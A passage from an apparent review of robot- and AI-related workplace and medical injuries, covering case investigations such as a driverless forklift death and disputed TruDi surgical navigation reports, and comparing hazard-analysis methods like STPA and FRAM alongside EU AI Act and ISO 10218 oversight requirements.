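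Temporary workers may be at greater risk because they don't know local practice. A permanent worker may know that one robot arm restarts by itself after a pause, or which colleague to ask before reaching into a cell. A new worker might copy colleagues who bypass a safeguard but not know what precautions they take. Temporary workers may also find it harder to object to a task if the factory can ask the agency for someone else.

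These explanations are untested. Agencies may have supplied a large share of the people working near robots, or factories may have given agency workers the most dangerous jobs. To find out, researchers would need to compare temporary and permanent workers who do the same task with the same robot, and record how long each has worked there. If new permanent workers got hurt as often as new temporary ones, unfamiliarity would be a more likely cause than agency employment.

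### Severe accidents

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied the most serious accidents, using reports that employers sent to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. They found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

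In the Ohio claims, by contrast, cuts and bruises were the most common injuries, and fewer than five claims included an amputation. Employers have to report amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA, but not most cuts and bruises. The two sets of records therefore cover different kinds of accidents, and the contrast between them doesn't show that robots in Ohio were less dangerous. A factory that used only the OSHA reports might concentrate on protecting fingers and overlook the back injuries that cause more of its staff to miss work.

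Sanders and colleagues looked for patterns in what people were doing when each accident happened and what set it off. They recommend guards, collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and more structured and detailed descriptions in the reports. An employer who writes only that a robot "caught" a worker's hand leaves out whether the worker thought the robot had stopped.

Deaths are rarer. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* reports 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. With so few deaths, investigators can study individual cases closely.

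### How a driverless forklift killed a worker

Investigators in Washington State examined a 2015 death at a water-bottling company. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes what probably happened. FACE is a NIOSH programme that investigates deaths at work to learn how to prevent similar ones.

The company's driverless forklifts navigated the warehouse using lasers and reflectors. If a forklift's sensors detected something in its path, the forklift sounded an alarm and stopped. Once the object was gone, it started again by itself. The manufacturer therefore required workers to activate the emergency stop before removing an object from its path.

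A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard one of these alarms. Investigators believe that a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks, and that he tried to remove it without activating the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. When the plastic came away, the forklift resumed operating, and the forks came down and crushed him.

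The forklift seems to have worked as its designers intended, and workers ordinarily remove obstacles. The combination was deadly because the forklift had only paused. The dock coordinator may have had the wrong mental model of the machine and thought it had fully stopped. Or he may have known the rule and forgotten it, or learned from colleagues that people usually skipped it without being harmed.

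The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's requirements into their written procedures, train workers in the specific hazards and make spot checks. Training would help most if the worker had misunderstood the machine, and spot checks would help most if skipping the emergency stop had become a norm. Recommending both was sensible because the investigators could not ask him what he believed. But their advice was to employers and relied on workers remembering to use the emergency stop. A forklift that waited for someone to press a restart button would also have protected a worker who forgot.

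The same programme described an operator who wore a demolition robot's remote control at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the control against the robot, which moved and pinned him against a wall. He hadn't activated the emergency stop either. The accident suggests that people often come close to machines that are ready to move, but it reveals little about trust in AI because a person controlled this robot directly.

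Schoonover and colleagues say that robot-related injuries have no standard code, so investigators look for cases by searching for keywords. The search may miss a case if the employer writes "forklift" without mentioning that it had no driver.

### Reports about medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of faults and injuries involving medical devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared these reports with the FDA's list of 1,357 authorised devices that use AI, and found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the list between 2021 and October 2025. Only about 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming, so the total is not a count of AI failures.

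The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame. Patients and hospitals may never report an error, especially if nobody noticed it. The number of reports therefore can't show how often AI harms patients, and could be too high or too low.

The parties involved in an incident can disagree about what kind of failure occurred. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed, and had told the FDA that some incidents were due to "user confusion". Reports of user confusion should prompt an investigation, because a display that confuses several doctors will probably confuse more.

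#### A sinus operation in Fort Worth

The best-documented dispute concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. According to the company, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

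In June 2022, Erin Ralph had an operation in Fort Worth, Texas, to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) dates the operation to 23 June, based on a court filing. Ralph had a stroke afterwards, and her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, and that an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, caused a clot.

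Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Reuters could not verify Ralph's claims, partly because a court order keeps the surgeon's records confidential. The surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, did not comment, and his lawyer cited patient privacy and the litigation. The case was ongoing when Reuters reported on it.

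Ralph was at first unsure of the cause. In August 2023, before suing Acclarent, she asked a court to help her gather evidence (Bishop, *AI Litigation Update*). *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), the appeal court's opinion on that request, lists the three explanations she wanted to investigate. The surgeon might have been negligent, including in how he used the device. The doctor monitoring her nervous system might have misread the signals or failed to pass on information. Or the navigation system might have been defective, particularly because of its AI.

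A trial court ordered Acclarent to answer questions under oath, but in June 2024 the appeal court reversed the order because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of the questioning outweighed the burden on the company. The appeal court made no finding about what caused her injury, so Acclarent's win does not mean that the court cleared its product.

The opinion also records a statement by Ralph's lawyer that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea" he was near the carotid artery. If so, the screen may have shown the instrument in the wrong place and the surgeon may have believed it. Or the screen may have been right, and the surgeon may have misread it or been looking elsewhere. The lawyer added that, according to the monitoring company's representative, everything had seemed to work properly. That does not establish whether anyone in the room had a doubt and told the surgeon.

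Even if the screen was wrong, the AI may not have been responsible. Surgeons had used TruDi for about three years before it had AI, and a navigation system can show the wrong position for simpler reasons. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of FDA data, describes a November 2021 recall of 1,543 TruDi suction instruments because of incorrect calibration. It warns that the error could lead to carotid artery damage if the surgeon doesn't notice it.

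A second recall, in September 2023, did involve software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the affected software version and curettes (scraping instruments). The stated reason was that the screen could show the tip of a curette in the wrong place. Neither recall notice gives AI as the reason or concerns the balloon used to widen a sinus, so neither explains what happened to Ralph.

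#### More reports after AI arrived

Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the AI was added, one of them about an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. The rate of reports rose about ninefold, from roughly 2.7 a year to 25.

This is a good reason to investigate, but if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports did not change. The recalls and lawsuits may have made people more likely to report a problem. To calculate a rate, investigators would need to know how many operations used TruDi and how many of those used its AI functions.

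A second patient, Donna Fernihough, also alleges that TruDi's AI contributed to a stroke she had after an operation in May 2023. The same surgeon operated on both women, so the system's effect can't be separated from the surgeon's in these two cases. Comparing his operations with and without TruDi, and other surgeons' results with it, would be more informative. Counting news stories or database entries wouldn't help, because they can rely on the same sources. The AI Incident Database's entry on Ralph, for example, is based on the Reuters investigation and a court filing, so it isn't independent confirmation.

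### What a useful report would record

The forklift death and the sinus operation are unusually well documented, yet the published accounts still leave out much of what happened between the people and the machines:

| What to record | Driverless forklift | Sinus operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did or displayed | Sounded an alarm, stopped, then restarted | Disputed |
| What the person believed | Unknown | Unaware of being near the artery, according to the patient's lawyer |
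| Who voiced a doubt, and the response | Not described | Not described |
| What colleagues usually did | Not described | Not described |

Without this information, investigators can rarely show that trust or poor communication helped cause an injury. If a report records only that a surgeon followed a navigation system and the patient was hurt, investigators can't tell whether the surgeon trusted the system too much or had no reason to doubt it.

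A useful report would first give the machine's model, its software version, whether its AI functions were on, and a log of what it displayed or did in the minutes before the accident. The log wouldn't depend on anyone's memory. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number, which would at least let researchers check later whether the robot used AI.

Investigators should ask the people involved, separately and soon after the incident, what they saw and what they expected to happen next. This is better than asking "Did you trust the robot?", because someone the robot has just hurt will probably say no. Investigators should also ask whether anyone had a doubt, whom they told and how that person responded. If nobody raised a doubt, the report should say so, because a blank space could also mean that nobody asked. For temporary staff, the report should include how long they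 had worked there and who had trained them.

People may not answer honestly if they fear punishment. Suresh and colleagues note that fear of retaliation keeps some workers from filing claims. FACE investigations are voluntary and anonymous, which should make it easier for workers to admit that everyone on a shift skipped the emergency stop. Long forms could also discourage reporting, so a factory could use a short form for every incident and investigate in detail only the serious ones and a random sample of near misses.

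Even perfect accident reports can't show how much a behavior adds to risk unless they are compared with ordinary work. Suppose nine in ten workers injured while clearing an obstacle had not activated the emergency stop. If workers skip it nine times in ten anyway, skipping it made no difference to their risk. If they skip it only one time in ten, clearing an obstacle without it is 81 times as dangerous as clearing one with it. The accident reports would be identical in both cases, so someone also has to count how often workers skip the emergency stop without being injured.

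## Sociotechnical methods for finding hazards before they cause harm

Hazard analysts try to find problems while a factory or hospital can still fix them, whereas accident investigators work backwards from an injury. A common approach is to test each part separately. Engineers check the robot's brakes, scanners and software, and managers check that workers have completed their training. This catches faulty parts, but it can miss hazards that arise from how parts interact, even when each part works correctly.

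The driverless forklift that killed a worker in Washington State restarted by itself, apparently as its designers intended, so testing the forklift alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives other examples. Sensors in the Mars Polar Lander's legs were supposed to signal the software to shut off the engines at touchdown. These sensors also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements, so the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In another case, rental cars had anti-theft devices that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The movement of the ferries carrying them triggered the devices, and the disabled cars brought the ferry service to a standstill.

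Testing parts separately works if each part behaves the same way alone as in the whole system, but people often behave differently. In the circuit-board experiment, students checked less well when a robot had checked first than when they worked alone.

Designers of safety equipment can overlook the risks it introduces. Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 papers on AI systems meant to protect industrial workers in *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*. They found that the papers covered some of the risks from the systems themselves much less than others.

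### Control loops and unsafe commands

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a computer program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on a model of what the process is doing, called a mental model when the controller is a person. If that model is wrong, even a careful person can give a dangerous command.

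Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which concerns a form of radiotherapy that adapts during treatment, lists harm to patients among the losses. The hazards include treating the wrong patient and giving the wrong dose. Analysts then draw the controllers, commands and feedback, and look for commands that could be unsafe in four ways:

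- nobody gives a command that the situation requires
- someone gives a command that is dangerous in the situation
- someone gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- a continuous command ends too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur and how to prevent it. A line in the diagram from a supervisor to a worker means only that the supervisor can give instructions, so the analysts also have to ask when the worker might ignore them.

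### A jam beside a mobile robot

In an invented factory example, an AI-guided robot on wheels brings boxes to a conveyor and lifts them into place with an arm. A box gets stuck, and a temporary worker in her first week goes to clear it. Her supervisor is in an office, watching the robot on a dashboard. The loss to prevent is an injury, and the hazard is that the robot moves while someone is within its reach.

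The supervisor can send "pause" and "restart" commands to the robot's software, which controls the wheels and the arm. Scanners on the robot detect nearby people and objects. The dashboard displays "area clear" when the scanners detect nobody. The worker can press a stop button on the robot and talk to the supervisor by radio. A production manager sets the supervisor's target for the shift and receives a record of every stoppage.

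| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The worker doesn't press the stop button before reaching into the conveyor |
| Given when dangerous | The supervisor restarts the robot while the worker is within reach |
| Wrong time or order | The supervisor pauses the robot only after the worker has reached in |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | A two-minute pause ends while the worker is still clearing the jam |

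#### Misplaced trust

The supervisor might restart the robot while the worker is kneeling behind the conveyor, where the scanners can't detect her. The dashboard displays "area clear", and after relying on it hundreds of times without an accident, the supervisor treats this as proof that nobody is there.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, describe a similar problem in hospitals, "AI omission trust", in which a clinician treats the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They expect this to be hard to prevent, because there is no advice to question, and hard to find afterwards, because the record contains no wrong advice that anyone followed. They have not tested these predictions.

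Training the supervisor to doubt the display would help only a little, because the supervisor has no better information in the office. A stronger safeguard is to let the robot restart only after the worker has stepped out of its reach and pressed a button there. The worker knows where she is even when the scanners don't detect her. If several people are clearing the jam, each needs a separate button or key. Otherwise, one of them could restart the robot while another is still inside.

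#### A lost message

The two-minute pause might end too soon because the worker's request for more time never reaches the supervisor. The worker calls on the radio, but someone else is talking on the same channel.

Closed-loop communication would help, since the lack of a reply would warn her that the supervisor hadn't heard. But she may have both hands in the conveyor and not notice the silence. Removing the time limit is safer, because a lost message would then leave the robot stopped. The factory would lose some production whenever people forgot to restart the robot, but a reminder on the dashboard could reduce that loss.

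#### A norm of not stopping the line

The worker might not press the stop button because nobody else does. Suppose the button stops the whole line, and restarting it takes five minutes. With 12 jams in a shift, pressing it every time would stop production for an hour. A temporary worker who hopes to be hired again has a strong reason to copy her colleagues.

More training wouldn't remove that reason, but the factory could install a button that stops only the robot and takes 20 seconds to reset, which would cut the lost time to four minutes a shift. The manager would also have to quit counting these stops against the supervisor. An ethnographer could then check whether people use the new button on busy shifts.

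#### Other causes and a real factory

*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts possible causes into four classes by where in the control loop things go wrong. This can reveal causes that have nothing to do with trust or norms. For instance, the supervisor may decide in time to pause the robot, but the command may take three seconds to cross a busy network. At one metre per second, the robot would travel three metres before receiving it. Or the command may arrive promptly, but the wheels may slide on an oily floor.

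*Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017) examines the use of STPA in an aircraft factory that was introducing robots and large vehicles driven by handheld control. Leveson and Thomas report that a team of eight employees and a facilitator spent about 300 hours on the analysis over three weeks. Workers elsewhere in the company had already switched off safety scanners that kept them from finishing their work on schedule. The team realised that if one operator did this, the next might drive the vehicle believing the scanners were still on.

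The team proposed a warning light or sound to show when the scanners were off. They also considered motors that would stop when the vehicle met resistance, because the scanners were often the only thing preventing a collision. The analysis connected production pressure, a missing message and a design fault. But the handbook gives no injury figures from before and after the changes, so the case doesn't show how much safer the factory became.

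### What FRAM would add

While STPA concentrates on commands that could be unsafe, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) starts from how people normally do the work. The analyst lists functions, activities such as "clear the jam" (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2022, *Teaming with industrial cobots*). Each function can have six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, control and time. The analyst draws the functions as hexagons and connects them where the output of one affects another.

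The analyst then asks how each function varies on ordinary days and how those variations combine. For example, clearing a jam takes longer when damp has softened the boxes, and the supervisor restarts the robot sooner when the line is behind schedule. Both variations are normal and cause no harm on most days.

FRAM is mainly qualitative, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why combinations matter. Suppose every clearing time and every restart time in the ranges below is equally likely, and that the supervisor doesn't know how long clearing will take.

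| Conditions | Time to clear the jam | Time until restart | Restarts before the worker has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60–150 seconds | 120–240 seconds | 4% |
| Soft boxes | 90–180 seconds | 120–240 seconds | 17% |
| Behind schedule | 60–150 seconds | 90–210 seconds | 17% |
| Both | 90–180 seconds | 90–210 seconds | 38% |

Adding the two separate increases to the ordinary rate would give only 29%. A manager who investigated soft boxes and late shifts separately would underestimate the danger of having both. FRAM's term for such effects is functional resonance. The analysis suggests additional safeguards, such as keeping the boxes dry or sending a second person to clear jams when the line is late.

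Some variation also makes work safer. An experienced colleague may notice that a jam is taking a long time to clear, walk over and radio the supervisor, asking them to wait. No procedure requires this, so a manager who cuts staff could remove the safeguard without knowing it existed. The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, reports survey data linking collaborative robots with working alone more often, which would leave fewer colleagues to notice such problems.

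### Who needs to see, predict or direct what

Interdependence analysis comes from work on coactive design by Johnson and colleagues. Adriaensen and colleagues contrast it with an older approach, introduced by Paul Fitts in 1951, that assigns each task to either the person or the machine, depending on which does it better. Fitts's approach doesn't show how the two could help each other.

In an interdependence analysis, the analyst divides the work into steps and records who can do each one and who could help. The analyst then works out what each member has to observe, predict or direct. For the jam, part of the result might look like this:

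| Step | Who does it | Who can help | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect people within reach | The robot, except behind the conveyor | The worker | A way for the worker to signal that she is there |
| Clear the jam | The worker | Nobody | A way for the worker to know that the robot will stay still |
| Restart the robot | The supervisor | The worker | A way for the supervisor to know that the worker has left |

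The worker has the information the robot lacks, but no direct way to give it to the robot. An STPA analyst could find the same gap, but would first have to think of an accident in which it mattered. However, an interdependence analyst could easily miss the production manager's targets, because the manager takes no part in clearing a jam.

### SEIPS in hospitals

SEIPS (the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) is a framework for studying healthcare. Analysts describe the people, tasks, tools, organisation and environment, and then examine how these affect care and its outcomes. With a later version, SEIPS 2.0, they look more closely at how people adapt their work over time.

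Holdsworth and colleagues used SEIPS 2.0 to plan their study of Stanford's deterioration alert. They noted that doctors spent most of the day moving between units and read records on mobile devices, while nurses usually stayed in one unit and used a computer on wheels. The same alert could therefore reach a nurse near the patient and a doctor several wards away, a difference that a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal.

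The researchers also planned to review the charts of 10% of the patients who triggered a high-risk alert, and to compare the findings with interviews and other records. SEIPS helps analysts decide what to collect and compare. It covers more of the workplace than a single control loop does, but gives less guidance on which combinations of factors are dangerous, so two analysts could describe the same ward under the same five headings and identify different hazards.

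### Do these methods find the right hazards?

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. These results would be strong evidence, but the handbook gives no figures for the comparisons, and Leveson and Thomas promote the method. An analyst can also find more hazards by listing everything imaginable, so a fair test has to count false alarms too.

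*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA, FRAM and two other methods with a benchmark analysis of an invented workplace. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's hazards and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst used each method, so STPA's results may be due to the analyst's skill. Because the benchmark was itself an analysis, the study shows how well the methods agreed with it, not how well they predict accidents.

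For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in 2021. In each, people from the mining industry tried four methods of finding hazards. The two traditional methods were a general discussion of hazards and an analysis of equipment failures. The others were STPA and SAfER, which examines how people make decisions. All four produced similar information. Participants rated the methods' effectiveness between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5, with SAfER highest and STPA second, but found STPA the hardest to learn. The researchers concluded that no method was enough alone.

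These ratings are weak evidence about accuracy, because nobody knew how many real hazards each method had missed. Each workshop had only eight or nine participants from industry. STPA also came last on the day's agenda, after about an hour on each of the other methods. By then the participants may have been tired, but they had already identified many of the hazards.

Comparisons in other industries also support combining methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes a study of mobile robots in which STPA did better than bowtie analysis, an older method. The researchers still recommended using both. Another study applied STPA, FRAM and two traditional methods to automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

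A more basic objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that some methods used in healthcare have shown low reliability. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* raises the same concern about methods that study whole workplaces, and adds that practitioners may not be using the methods researchers recommend. In the factory case, an analyst who had never worked a late shift might not think to ask why people avoid the stop button.

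Several analysts can find more hazards than one. Dallat, Salmon and Goode's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that the method was highly valid when several people's results were pooled. If three analysts each independently find half of the hazards, together they find about 88%. The gain is smaller if they all miss the same ones, so a team should include people with different jobs, including temporary workers. Pooling also adds false alarms, which someone has to rule out.

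A list of hazards may be incomplete no matter how many analysts work on it. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that reaches for an object using an outdated estimate of its position just as a person's hand enters the space. Analysts can use STPA to trace this hazard to late feedback, but only if their model includes that feedback.

Predictions that people act on are also hard to test. If a factory removes a hazard and no accident follows, the analysis may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving analysts only the documents that existed before a known accident. For example, several teams who hadn't heard of the forklift death could analyse the warehouse with different methods. Researchers could then count how many teams identified the automatic restart as a danger, and how many of the other hazards they listed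 never caused harm.

### What the formal rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much.

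The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). EU-OSHA says that AI used as a safety component of a machine may count as high-risk, so a factory would first have to check whether the duties cover its robot.

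An STPA diagram could help show that the supervisor can stop the robot and gets the feedback needed to decide when. An interdependence table could show what information is missing. Neither can show that a real supervisor would notice when "area clear" is wrong. A supervisor who does notice may still accept the message, since the clinicians in Choudhury's pilot study often accepted wrong recommendations despite trusting them less.

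The factory could use Joint Activity Testing, with some misleading displays among the cases, to find out what supervisors do. It could also code recordings of radio calls, as researchers did with intensive care teams, to see how often workers' messages get an answer.

Article 14 also concerns the people assigned to oversee the system. In the factory, that is probably the supervisor, although the temporary worker is in more danger and has better information. The article's list of abilities doesn't include having enough time to step in, which a NATO working group described by the National Academies committee included among its conditions for meaningful control. If the robot arm can reach the worker in half a second, a supervisor in an office can't prevent the injury, even if the stop button works perfectly.

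ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is more specific about such physical dangers. Its 2025 revision incorporated requirements from a separate document on collaborative robots. In the factory case, it would cover the robot's arm, while the wheeled base might fall under other standards.

EU-OSHA describes four ways to protect people who share a space with a robot. The robot can stand still while someone is in the space, move only when a person guides it by hand, keep a safe distance, or limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. Engineers can test most of this with instruments. For example, a robot might move at 1 metre per second towards a worker who is approaching it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, the gap between them could shrink by up to 1.3 metres in that time. The safe distance has to be at least that, plus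 an allowance for sensor errors.

The rules for restarting matter most in the factory case. EU-OSHA explains that after a safety function fails, someone outside the shared space must deliberately restart the robot. But a robot that stopped only because a person entered may resume as soon as the person leaves. If the scanners can't detect a worker kneeling behind the conveyor, the robot could resume as though she had left, without any safety function having reported a failure.

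A thorough risk assessment should catch this, and EU-OSHA considers one essential before a factory introduces such robots. The agency also lists overreliance, poor training and increased work pace among the risks to assess. But Adriaensen and colleagues, writing before the standards were revised in 2025, pointed out that they didn't prescribe a particular method for assessing risk. A factory could therefore check only distances, forces and stopping times, and miss both the gap behind the conveyor and the reason workers avoid the stop button.
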